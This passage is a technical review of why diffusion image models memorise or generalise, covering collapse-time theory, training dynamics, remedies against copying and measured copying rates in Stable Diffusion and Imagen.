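The speciation time depends on Λ, the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most. If the data consist of two very different classes, this direction separates them. After noising, the variance in that direction is aΛ from the images plus 1 − a from the noise. The class becomes visible when these two terms are about equal. For large Λ, this happens near a = 1/Λ, or t = ½ ln Λ.

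Mirafzali and Marinescu work out the simplest case, in which half of the data sit at a number m and half at −m. The distribution of noisy values has one peak while a is below 1/(1 + m²) and two peaks above that. A cooling magnet changes in a similar way when it goes from having no preferred direction to pointing north or south. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) gives separate definitions for the moment when a trajectory commits to a class and the moment when the distribution changes shape. In Mirafzali and Marinescu's plot of six training points in two clusters, a trajectory's cluster can be predicted with 95 percent certainty slightly after the second peak appears.

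### The entropy criterion for collapse

Biroli and colleagues explain collapse by comparing volumes. Adding noise to one training image spreads it over a cloud with a radius of about √(d(1 − a)). When the noise is light, the n clouds don't touch. A noisy picture inside one of them must have come from that cloud's training image, which the denoiser returns. As the noise increases, the clouds grow until they fill the whole region that noisy photographs occupy, including photographs of scenes outside the training set. Beyond that point, you can no longer tell which training image a noisy picture came from.

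Entropy measures the logarithm of the volume that a distribution typically fills, which turns this comparison into an equation. Let s be the entropy per coordinate of noisy photographs in general. For n separate clouds the corresponding entropy is

s_sep = (ln n)/d + ½ + ½ ln(2π(1 − a))

At the start of generation, s_sep is larger than s by (ln n)/d. As the noise falls, s_sep drops without limit, while s levels off at the entropy of clean photographs. Collapse happens at the noise level where the two are equal.

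For standard Gaussian data, in which every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the equation has a short solution. The noisy data have variance a + (1 − a) = 1 in every coordinate, so s is always ½ + ½ ln(2π). Setting this equal to s_sep leaves (ln n)/d + ½ ln(1 − a) = 0, and therefore

1 − a = n^(−2/d)

Comparing the terms of the empirical distribution directly gives the same condition. When noise is added to a training image from standard Gaussian data, the other images together contribute about n(1 − a)^(d/2) times as much to the sum as the original image does. This factor equals 1 at exactly the same noise level. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe the weights as the probabilities of n energy levels in a physical system whose temperature is the noise variance, so that collapse is the point at which the system, as it cools, freezes into its lowest level.

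### A billion images in 16,384 dimensions

A latent image in the first generation of Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers. If these behaved like standard Gaussian data and the training set held a billion images, collapse would happen at t ≈ 3.0, where the noise variance is (10⁹)^(−2/16,384), or 0.9975. Only about 0.25 percent of the variance would be signal. The picture would look like static, but its trajectory would already lead to one training image.

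An image this noisy can still be identified among a billion because it has so many coordinates. Picking one image out of a billion takes about 30 bits. At this noise level each coordinate supplies only 0.0018 bits, so 16,384 coordinates supply about 30. An image with twice as many independent coordinates could be identified at about half the signal share.

The change is abrupt. At a signal share of 0.1 percent, the original image typically has only a few millionths of the total weight, but at 0.5 percent the other billion images together typically have less than two billionths of it. For a single trajectory, the change usually falls somewhere between 0.2 and 0.35 percent, depending on how the random noise lines up with the image.

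Prompts make collapse happen earlier in sampling. A model trained on captioned images minimises its loss separately for each caption, so the ideal denoiser averages only the images that share the caption. If k images share it, k replaces n in the formula. With k = 1, the noise variance at collapse is 1, so the output is fixed as that image from the first step. A caption such as "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" may well belong to one photograph, perhaps with duplicates. For a prompt that matches no caption in the training set, the loss does not determine what the network should do.

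### How many images would prevent it

Adding training images delays collapse, but the delay grows very slowly with the number of images. Under the Gaussian condition, delaying collapse until the noise variance has fallen to v takes n = v^(−d/2) images, which is 10^d for v = 0.01. In 16,384 dimensions, delaying collapse until even half of the variance is signal would take 2^8,192 images, or about 10^2,466. Biroli and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality for diffusion models, because the number of images has to grow exponentially with the dimension. When pixel values are continuous, no finite training set prevents collapse entirely.

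Real images have a much lower intrinsic dimension than their number of pixels. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) calculates the collapse time for data on a flat p-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space. Here p replaces d, so the noise variance at collapse becomes n^(−2/p). This is because noise at right angles to the surface leaves the noisy image equally far off the surface whichever training image it came from, so that noise doesn't help identify the training image.

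With a billion images and p = 26, the low estimate for ImageNet, collapse would wait until about 80 percent of the variance was signal. But this figure assumes a variance of 1 in each of the 26 directions, which leaves the images much closer together than ordinary latent images. If each of the 16,384 latent numbers has a variance of about 1 and all of this variation lies in 26 directions, the variance in each direction is 630. The general form of Biroli and colleagues' formula, with variance σ² in each of p directions, is

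aσ² / (1 − a) = n^(2/p) − 1

and it puts collapse at a signal share of 0.62 percent.

| Intrinsic dimension p | Signal share at collapse, variance 1 per direction | Signal share at collapse, total variance 16,384 | Images needed to delay collapse to 1 percent noise, variance 1 per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 3.7% | 10^10 |
| 26 | 80% | 0.62% | 10^26 |
| 100 | 34% | 0.31% | 10^100 |
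| 1,000 | 4.1% | 0.26% | 10^1,000 |
| 16,384 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 10^16,384 |

A low intrinsic dimension therefore enormously reduces the number of images needed, but by itself it hardly delays collapse for a training set of realistic size. The delay depends on how far apart the images are compared with the noise, and packing the same variation into fewer directions doesn't bring them closer together. The larger total variance also raises the number of images needed in 26 dimensions from 10^26 to about 10^62, and neither number is attainable.

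Real images also vary much more in some directions than in others, so they need not collapse in all directions at once. In the theory of Achilli and colleagues, the model loses the ability to vary the most salient features first and finer details later. Between these two stages, a model would repeat the main features of a training image but vary the details, producing something much like a partial copy.

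### Tests on real images

Biroli and colleagues tested both times on networks trained with small photographs and handwritten digits, using two classes from each collection. To find the speciation time, they stopped a trajectory partway, made two clones and continued each with different random noise. A classifier then checked whether both clones ended in the same class. They do so half the time, as expected by chance, if they separate early, and nearly always if they separate late.

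| Collection | Numbers per image | Λ | Predicted speciation time t | Signal share at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, horses and cars | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 6% |
| ImageNet at 16 × 16, pandas and seashores | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 33% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32, pandas and seashores | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 8% |
| LSUN, churches and conference rooms | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 1.7% |

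Agreement rose from one half to nearly one around the predicted time in all five collections, but the prediction is only approximate. Biroli and colleagues computed Λ from the first colour channel alone. If the three channels vary together, the full value could be up to three times as large, which would add as much as 0.55 to the predicted times for colour images. Their theory determines the time only to within a shift of about this size.

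The two ImageNet rows show the effect of pixel dimension alone. Doubling the width and height of the pictures quadrupled Λ and lowered the signal share at speciation from 33 to 8 percent, although the larger pictures show the same two subjects. The noise is independent in every pixel, so it averages out over more pixels in a larger picture.

To study collapse, Biroli and colleagues trained on only 200 LSUN images and 2,000 ImageNet images. They measured the collapse time both by checking when clones began to end at the same training image and by recording the last moment at which a trajectory's nearest training image changed. The two measurements agreed well with each other and with the entropy criterion. This is good evidence for the timing of collapse in a model that memorises, but it doesn't show that a model trained on a large collection would memorise, because the researchers chose small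 training sets so that the network could fit the empirical score closely.

### Discrete data and paired data

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to other kinds of data. In *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima study data made of yes-or-no values, such as black-and-white pixels, where noise flips values at random. The same two criteria give the speciation and collapse times for such data.

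A finite training set can prevent collapse if the data are discrete. In a model where each of N pixels independently takes its class's usual value with probability q, collapse disappears once the number of training images exceeds e^(NH), where H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). For 784 pixels and q = 0.9, that is about 10^111 images. A training set that large would contain so many of the typical images that repeating one would hardly count as memorisation.

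Takahashi and colleagues trained a discrete diffusion model on black-and-white MNIST digits, and its trajectories for 1 and 8 separated close to the predicted step, 294 out of 500. Collapse was hard to observe on MNIST because its data are strongly correlated, so they tested it on three groups of 1,000 films, each film described by 1,128 yes-or-no tags. Clones had about the same probability of ending at the same film in all three groups, when each was measured at its predicted collapse time. They calculated these probabilities from the exact formula for the training data, so the test supports the criterion but doesn't show that a trained network collapses.

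*Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen, 2026) studies models that generate two kinds of data together, such as a picture and its sound. It splits each pair into a common part and a difference part. Stronger coupling between the two kinds of data makes the common part collapse earlier and the difference part later. Between the two collapses, the sample already has the shared content of a particular training pair, but not yet the details that distinguish the pair's two halves.

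For the pair, the two effects nearly cancel, so the coupling barely changes the joint collapse time. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) proves a similar result for one class of noising processes with an added circulating drift, where the drift doesn't change the collapse time at all. Adjusting the noising process in these ways is therefore unlikely to prevent memorisation. But Albrychiewicz and colleagues got their collapse results by solving their equations, and their experiments with a network trained on MNIST concern speciation.

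### The assumption of an exact fit

All these collapse times assume a model that fits the empirical score exactly, which practical models don't do. When Biroli and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 40,000 LSUN images instead of 200, it generated new churches and conference rooms. The exact empirical score of those 40,000 images would still have led every trajectory back to one of them. Bonnaire and colleagues note that memorisation disappears in practice long before the number of images becomes exponential in the dimension, because training usually produces a smoother score than the ideal one.

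## Why trained networks usually stop short of copying

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a trained network's score is smoother than the empirical score. The network may be too small to store its training set, its design may favour smooth functions, or training may end before copying begins. For large training sets, the last explanation has the strongest evidence, while the network's design helps to explain what it learns when it does not copy.

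### How much a network can store

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained a widely used diffusion model called EDM on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs. They checked 10,000 generated images at intervals during training and never found a copy. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest, a test that several of the later experiments also use. When they trained on only 5,000 or 2,000 photographs, copies appeared. With 1,000 photographs and ten times as much training, over 90 percent of the generated images were copies.

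They then measured the largest training set at which at least 90 percent of a model's output consists of copies, which they call effective model memorization. This size depended strongly on image resolution. The last column below multiplies it by the number of values in each image.

| Image size | Values per image | Largest memorisable set | Pixel values in that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 images | 3.1 million |
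| 16 × 16 | 768 | slightly over 4,000 | 3.1 million |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |

Extra dimensions make copying easier for the ideal denoiser but harder for a real network, because each image takes more storage. The total in the last column varies by only a factor of two, so the network seems able to store a roughly fixed number of pixel values.

A larger network has more capacity to memorise images, but how many it memorises also depends on its shape and training. When Gu and colleagues widened the network to 219 million parameters, it could memorise about 5,000 images at the full resolution, or one pixel value for every 14 parameters. When they deepened it to 138 million parameters instead, the limit was only between 1,000 and 2,000 images, and a shallower version did better. For a set of 2,000 images, strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during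 training, cut the share of generated images that were copies from 61 percent to 0.03 percent.

One of their results shows that storage alone can't explain why the model didn't copy CIFAR-10. They gave each of the 50,000 photographs its own label, unrelated to its content, and trained the model to generate an image for a given label. Within 12,000 passes through the data, more than 65 percent of the images it generated were copies. Without labels, the same model produced no copies in as many passes. The labels require an extra layer, which adds some storage, but the photographs can't be stored there. In a test with 5,000 photographs and 1,000 random labels, about five photographs shared each label, and the proportion of copies still rose from about 10 percent to over 90.

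A likely reason is that labels make the ideal function much simpler. Without them, the network has to identify which of 50,000 photographs a noisy picture came from, and its output has to switch abruptly from one photograph to another as the noisy picture changes. If each photograph has a unique label, the correct output for a given label is always the same photograph. The model trained without labels probably had the capacity to store many of the photographs but didn't learn the abrupt function needed to retrieve them.

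### What the network's design favours

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues measured how much a network's output depends on which images it was trained on. They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces, drew two sets with no face in common, and trained a network of the same design on each. They then started both networks from the same noise.

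With up to 100 faces in each set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the output resembled a training face but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the closest face in either set. This is strong evidence against copying, because two networks with no training images in common can't both copy the same one. It doesn't prove that they learned the true distribution of faces, since networks of the same design could share the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore trained networks on synthetic images for which theory gives the best achievable accuracy, and these networks came close to it.

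To see what the networks had learned, they looked at how a denoiser responds to small changes in its input. Around a given noisy picture y, it splits the picture into patterns and weakens each one by some factor:

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

Each eₖ is a pattern the same size as the picture, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the strength of that pattern in y, and λₖ is the factor that multiplies this strength. If a pattern has strength c in the clean picture and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best factor is c² / (c² + σ²). A pattern three times as strong as the noise keeps 90 percent of its strength, while one a third as strong keeps 10 percent.

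The patterns were waves that run along the contours of the picture and ripple across its even areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, because they are waves that follow the shapes in each picture. They suit photographs, which consist largely of even areas with clean edges, and producing them doesn't require any particular training image. The networks also used these waves on synthetic images for which other patterns would have worked better, so the tendency to use them comes at least partly from the network rather than the data.

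Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain new images by two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality: each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The other is equivariance, which means that the network applies the same rule at every position. A network with both properties can't compute the ideal denoiser, because it can't compare the whole noisy picture with whole training images. The best it can do is to compare patches. Its estimate for the pixel at position p is

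x̂(p) = Σ w(i, q) · xᵢ(q)

where the sum runs over every training image i and every position q in it. The weight w(i, q) has the same form as in the ideal denoiser, except that the distance is between the noisy patch around p and the shrunken training patch around q.

As the noise falls, each pixel settles on one training patch, but pixels in different parts of the picture can settle on patches from different images. The result is a mosaic whose small regions resemble training images, although the whole picture does not resemble any one of them. Even if a picture had only 16 patches and each could come from any of 1,000 images, there would be 10^48 combinations, although most would not fit together at the seams. Such a model could therefore reproduce small pieces of training images that would not be detected by comparing whole images.

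Neither account covers every modern generator. Gu and colleagues point out that locality and equivariance don't fully describe networks with self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Many newer diffusion models, called diffusion transformers, consist mainly of self-attention layers. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found no harmonic bases in a transformer trained on pixels, but it did find that the transformer generalised better when its attention was more local. This supports at least the locality part of Kamb and Ganguli's explanation.

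Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, note that harmonic bases still lack a precise mathematical definition. They propose instead to compute from an untrained network which directions in image space it will model well. In one test they placed the same simple data in two different subspaces of a 256-dimensional space and trained the same transformer on each. Output quality differed consistently, although only the subspace had changed. A network's design affects what it learns, but these results don't show when it will start to copy.

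### The two training times

Bonnaire and colleagues found that a network first learns to generate good images and only much later begins to copy its training images. They trained a convolutional network with 4 million parameters on greyscale celebrity faces of 32 by 32 pixels, using sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. At 40 points during training they generated 10,000 images and counted the copies. They also measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

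The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many faces the set contained. Copies first appeared later, after a number of steps proportional to the size of the set. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided the number of steps by the number of faces and scaled each copying curve by its final height, the curves lined up and began to rise at about 300 steps per face.

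For 1,024 faces, the network should therefore begin to copy after about 300,000 steps. In the example, it had produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps 47 percent of its output was copies. For 32,768 faces, the rule gives about 10 million steps, and even after 11 million the network was still almost as accurate on new faces as on its training faces. With about 330 faces, copying would begin at the same time as the images became good, and with fewer faces it would begin earlier than that.

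Each step used 512 faces, so at 300 steps per face in the training set, the network had seen each face about 150,000 times before it began to copy. At least for sets of 128 to 512 faces, the number of repetitions alone doesn't determine when copying starts. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by training networks on sets of those sizes and using the whole set at every step, so after the same number of steps, every network had seen each of its faces the same number of times. Copying still began later for larger sets, in proportion to their size.

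Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified network that has a fixed random first layer and a trainable second layer. Gradient descent reduces each independent component of this network's error like e^(−λτ), where τ is the training time and λ depends on the component. A component with λ = 1 is mostly gone by time 1, and one with λ = 0.001 by time 1,000. They proved that the values of λ fall into two separate groups when the network and the training set are both large and the network is much larger than the training set. The large values correspond to the general shape of the distribution and don't depend on the number of training images. The small ones correspond to details specific to the training set, and the time needed to learn them grows in proportion to the number of images.

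This fits with how abruptly the empirical score changes. Under light noise, the empirical score has a smooth part, which is close to the score of all faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular faces in the training set. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so a network whose training stops between the two times has learned only the smooth part.

Capacity still matters in this account. In the simplified network, once there are more training images than hidden units, the network can't memorise them however long it trains. In the experiments on faces, doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the training time needed to reach good quality and the time before copying began. A user who stops training in time can therefore have a large network without copying.

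*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, 2025) independently found the same proportional law in diffusion models for text as well as images. The law concerns copying, which is not quite the same as overfitting. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the error on new images began to rise some time before the first copies appeared. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) also separates the two, because models can fit their training objective too closely and still generate new images.

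The figure of 300 steps per image depends on how the model is trained. Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, while most practical models use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. On synthetic data, Adam gave the same proportional law, but training reached both times in far fewer steps. Gu and colleagues' models had started to copy photographs from training sets of 2,000 and 5,000 within 4,000 passes, far fewer than 150,000.

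### The noise levels at which copying forms

A diffusion model uses the same network at every noise level, and copying could in principle arise at any of them. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) found where it arises using two EDM models, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and the other on all 50,000. The first produced copies in 92.2 percent of samples and the second in none. The researchers then let one model do most of the denoising and switched to the other for a range of noise levels.

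EDM adds noise of standard deviation σ to an image without shrinking it, which corresponds to a signal share of a = 1/(1 + σ²).

| Noise levels exchanged | Signal share | Small-set model, with the other model's denoising there | Large-set model, with the other model's denoising there |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 8.4 | below 1.4% | 93.0% copies | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 1.4% to 98% | 0% | 92.2% |
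| σ below 0.14 | above 98% | 91.0% | 0% |

The exchange made a difference only in the middle range, where it completely reversed the result. That range is wide, but another test narrows it. Dodson and colleagues added noise to new photographs, had the small-set model denoise them in a single step and counted how often the result was a copy of a training image. The rate peaked at about 26 percent for signal shares between 3 and 45 percent and fell almost to zero under very light noise. By contrast, the ideal denoiser for the same 1,000 photographs returns a training image nearly every time under light noise.

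Dodson and colleagues attribute the difference to which noisy images the network is trained on. The noisy versions of a training image lie on a thin shell around it. Under light noise these shells don't touch, so training doesn't constrain the network's output in the space between them. Infinitely many functions fit the shells perfectly, and the network's inductive biases determine its output elsewhere. A noisy version of a new photograph falls between the shells, so the network doesn't pull it towards a training image.

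Under heavy noise, the shells cover nearly everywhere a noisy photograph could land, so the network can learn the ideal denoiser well. But at this noise level, the ideal denoiser returns a blend of many images, which depends almost entirely on their average and on how their pixels vary together. At medium noise, the shells still cover much of the space, and the ideal denoiser already returns a single training image. A network that learns the ideal denoiser well at these levels therefore learns to copy, and the remaining steps only add detail to that image.

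### Training against copying

If copying forms at medium noise, leaving those levels out of training should prevent it. Dodson and colleagues tried this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, skipping noise levels from σ = 1 to σ = 5. The share of copies fell from 78.8 to 0.7 percent, and the FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35. An earlier remedy, adding 2,000 images of pure noise as a second class, resulted in 9 percent copies and an FID of 2.58.

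The remedy worked less well on 1,024 greyscale faces. Skipping a tenth of the 1,000 noise levels reduced copies from 75 to 43 percent, and skipping a quarter reduced them to 9 percent. Wider gaps also lowered quality somewhat, and the best compromise was a gap in the middle of the tested range.

In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) adapt Ambient Diffusion, a method for training on corrupted images, to reduce copying. They choose a noise level as a switching point and make one noisy version of each training image at that level. Below the switching point, the network trains on the clean images as usual. Above it, the network trains only on the noisy versions, with more noise added.

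The network can still learn to estimate the clean image from these. The best estimate of the slightly noisy version is a fixed mixture of the best estimate of the clean image and the very noisy input. Training can therefore mix the network's output with the very noisy input and compare the result with the slightly noisy version, which teaches the network to estimate the clean image. A perfect solution would still memorise the noisy versions at the switching point, but these don't contain enough information to recover the originals exactly. Noise is also hard to memorise, because it can't be compressed.

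Shah and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why quality need not suffer. A training set contains many rare kinds of image with only one example each, and a model that ignores those examples does badly on those kinds. Heavy noise makes different kinds of image indistinguishable, so the model loses little by ignoring single examples at those noise levels. Under light noise, where fine detail forms, it can still use detail from the training images.

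They counted copies by comparing an embedding of each generated image with those of the training images. An embedding is a short list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The table gives the results at the strictest similarity threshold for each collection.

| Training images | Copies, standard training | Copies, Ambient method | FID, standard | FID, Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 faces | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.2 | 15.1 |
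| 1,000 faces | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| 3,000 faces | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |
| 300 from CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet, reduced in size | 25.9% | 5.5% | 50.2 | 47.2 |

Training only on noisy images reduced copies further, to 10.6 percent for 300 faces, but raised the FID to 27.9. The combination avoids most of this loss of quality. Its advantage nearly disappears at 3,000 faces, where standard training already produces few copies.

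Shah and colleagues and Dodson and colleagues differ mostly in which noise levels they call heavy. Shah and colleagues present their method as a remedy for heavy noise, which Dodson and colleagues consider harmless. But the switching points that gave Shah and colleagues the best compromises lie between σ = 0.4 and σ = 4, so their noisy versions cover much of what Dodson and colleagues call medium noise. Both groups agree that copying does not begin at the lightest noise, even though the ideal denoiser copies most faithfully there.

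### The disputes of 2026

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) describes the question of why large models don't memorise as "largely resolved". According to the paper, the time needed to start copying grows in proportion to the number of training images, so for large collections it exceeds any reasonable training budget. Marion and Wu think researchers should now ask what a model learns before copying begins.

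Their own experiments, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs, show why the existing theories don't answer this. Enlarging either the model or the training set improved the best quality the model reached before copying began, but a larger model started copying sooner, while a larger training set delayed it. A theory based only on the ratio of model size to data can't explain why both changes improved quality. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also improved quality before copying began, but the main theory about learning rates describes only the end of training.

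Marion and Wu also found, unexpectedly, that midway through training the output became more like real photographs, then less, then more again, while the training error was already low. They tested whether the network was learning different noise levels at different speeds, but found no pattern that would explain this. They didn't see the effect on ImageNet, so it may be specific to small collections.

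The model's output had nearly the same FID against training photographs as against new ones, even after the model had begun to copy. A good FID is therefore no evidence that a model generates new images. The results for Ambient Diffusion and for skipped noise levels are convincing only because the researchers counted copies separately.

Marion and Wu found that in batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying began. That amounts to a fixed number of passes through the data, whatever the size of the set. This is hard to reconcile with the control experiment of Bonnaire and colleagues, in which the number of steps grew in proportion to the size of the set. If Marion and Wu's rule held up to batches containing the whole set, the number of steps would be the same for every set. The optimiser is probably not the reason for the discrepancy, because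 Bonnaire and colleagues saw the same growth with Adam on synthetic data. Larger batches may stop speeding up memorisation beyond some size, but neither group tested batch sizes between 128 images and the whole set.

Both rules imply that large collections delay copying, but the dispute affects how to extrapolate. If copying depends only on the number of passes, a company can compare its own number of passes with the threshold from a small experiment. If the number of passes needed also grows with the collection, that comparison would overstate the risk.

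*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict copying without training the full model. It extends Kadkhodaie and colleagues' comparison of two networks into a quantity called model information, which measures how much a generated image reveals about which model produced it. One image is enough to identify the model if each model copies its own training set, but it reveals almost nothing if all the models have learned the same distribution.

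A simple case shows how model information depends on the number of training images, N. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in d dimensions and the model learns only how the coordinates vary together. When N is below d, the training images don't span the space, so the model has no variation in d − N directions, and these directions identify the training set. When N is well above d, model information falls roughly as d²/(4N). Real images don't have such a sharp threshold, so Pai and colleagues assume many groups of coordinates with different thresholds and fit the typical threshold, which they call the critical training-set size.

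The experiments covered models with 6.7 to 83 million parameters and training sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, with four models trained for each combination. At every model size, about half the output was copies when the training set was a quarter of the critical size, and copies vanished when it was just above that size. At that point the images were new but blurred, and the FID temporarily got worse. The images became sharper with still more data.

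Pai and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the three smaller model sizes and predicting the results for the largest one trained on 250,000 photographs. Model information came within 7 percent of the prediction and the FID within 15 percent, and no image was a copy, as predicted. This is a real test because both the model and the training set lay outside the fitted range, though only modestly. The formula also has no term for training time, and a model trained for much longer might well have a larger critical size.

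### From small images to commercial models

The proportional delay is the finding most likely to carry over to commercial models, because different groups have seen it with different networks, optimisers and kinds of data. The margin is also very large. Even if copying began after 4,000 passes, as in Gu and colleagues' small sets, a model trained on a billion images would have to process 4 trillion images first. This argument applies to typical images and does not cover those with many duplicates in the collection.

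The storage limits are a weaker guide. At one stored value for every 14 parameters, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 4,400 latent images of 16,384 numbers each. That is a tiny fraction of a billion images, which suggests that such a model couldn't fill its output with copies. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and effective model memorization measures only the point at which nearly all the output consists of copies. A model can still copy a few hundred images and generate new ones the rest of the time.

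Prompts are the main reason for caution, because most of these experiments used models without text input. The random labels on CIFAR-10 turned a model that never copied into one that mostly did, and a detailed caption that belongs to a single photograph works much like a unique label. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) warns that results for models with no condition, or with only a class label, may not apply when the condition carries more information.

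The remedies are also weaker in that setting. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, continuing its training on 10,000 captioned images. Their method alone lowered the average similarity between generated images and their nearest training images only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing method that counteracts memorised captions lowered it to 0.208, and the two together lowered it to 0.192.

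Fine-tuning also removes the protection of a huge training set, because the new set is usually small. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of ten kinds of object and compared captions that named the object with a single caption, "a picture", for every photograph.

| Fine-tuning method | Caption | Copies with 400 photographs | Copies with 1,000 | Copies with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
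| All parameters | "a picture" | 22.0% | 2.9% | 0.06% |
| All parameters | names the object | 46.9% | 10.7% | 0.21% |
| Large add-on (rank 1,024) | names the object | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Small add-on (rank 16) | names the object | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The add-ons use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The rank determines how many are added. A model trained on billions of images can still copy almost half the time after fine-tuning on a few hundred, and how much it copies depends on how many parameters the user trains.

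## When copies do appear, and how often

The larger the training set, the longer a generator can train before it starts copying, so one trained on hundreds of millions of images should reproduce hardly any that appear only once, under a caption much like many others. Most of the copies that researchers have found in large generators are of images that appear thousands of times in web collections or have captions that fit only one picture.

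### Duplicated images

The first Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimated in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* that roughly 700 million of the collection's images, about a third, are duplicates. Around 500 million of the duplicates are identical files, according to Webster (2023) in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*.

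An image that appears k times in the training set counts k times in the training loss. If an image appears 1,000 times and the model goes through the set five times, the model trains on that image 5,000 times. The small models that Gu and colleagues trained had begun to copy within 4,000 passes. The comparison is rough, because when copying starts doesn't depend only on the number of repetitions, but it shows that a heavily duplicated image can get as much training as an image in a tiny collection.

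Duplication affects copying only when some images are repeated more than others. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that training on a collection in which every image appears 1,000 times should give the same model as training on it without duplicates, if the number of training updates is the same. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked for matches among 12 million of its training images. A random image from this set had 11.6 duplicates on average, while the images that closely matched the model's output had 34.1.

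Even so, the model doesn't copy every heavily duplicated image. Webster, Simon and colleagues took 100 of the most duplicated images in LAION-2B and generated nine pictures from the caption of each. The model reproduced one photograph of Sylvester Stallone every time, whatever the seed, but produced altered versions of several other heavily duplicated images.

### Captions that identify one image

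The ideal denoiser averages the training images that share a caption, so a thousand copies of one image with the same caption lead it back to that image. If each copy has a different caption, each caption gets only a small part of the extra training. Copying should therefore depend on duplicated captions as well as duplicated images.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, searched 8 million LAION images for groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures and found about 50 groups. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each. The model closely copied pictures from some groups, but only groups whose captions also resembled one another.

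They confirmed this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on small sets in which some images appeared more often than others. When each duplicate kept the same caption, copying generally increased with the number of duplicates. When they spread 20 different captions over the duplicates of each image, copying decreased as they added duplicates, but image quality also fell somewhat.

Copying also depended on the captions. Models trained with the same caption, "An image", for every picture copied least, those trained with unique captions made of random words copied more, and those trained with a specific description of each picture copied most. This differs a little from Gu and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, where meaningless labels were enough to make a model copy, probably because the network that processes the captions had been trained to represent meaningful text and stayed fixed in this experiment.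 When Somepalli and colleagues trained that network as well, copying increased for every kind of caption, and the increase for random captions was among the largest.

A phrase that many captions share can also lead a model to reproduce a particular image. In the 2022 experiments, Somepalli and colleagues found that a stock phrase from shops selling wall art produced the same sofa in about 20 percent of the pictures, whatever artwork the prompt described. They took all 9,000 of their main prompts from captions in the training set, but every copy they found was of a training image other than the one its caption came from.

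### Rare images

An image unlike any other should also be easier to memorise. The ideal denoiser has no similar images to blend it with, so it returns that image alone even when the noise is fairly heavy.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues ranked training images by their average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the most isolated ones. Imagen, a Google generator with 2 billion parameters, reproduced 3 of the 500 most isolated images. None of the three had a duplicate in the training set, so removing duplicates can't prevent all copying. Stable Diffusion, with 890 million parameters, reproduced none of its 10,000 most isolated images.

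Some images also seem easy for any kind of model to memorise. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues extracted 1,280 training images from diffusion models and 361 from a GAN. The two lists shared 244 images, although chance would have produced an overlap of only about 10.

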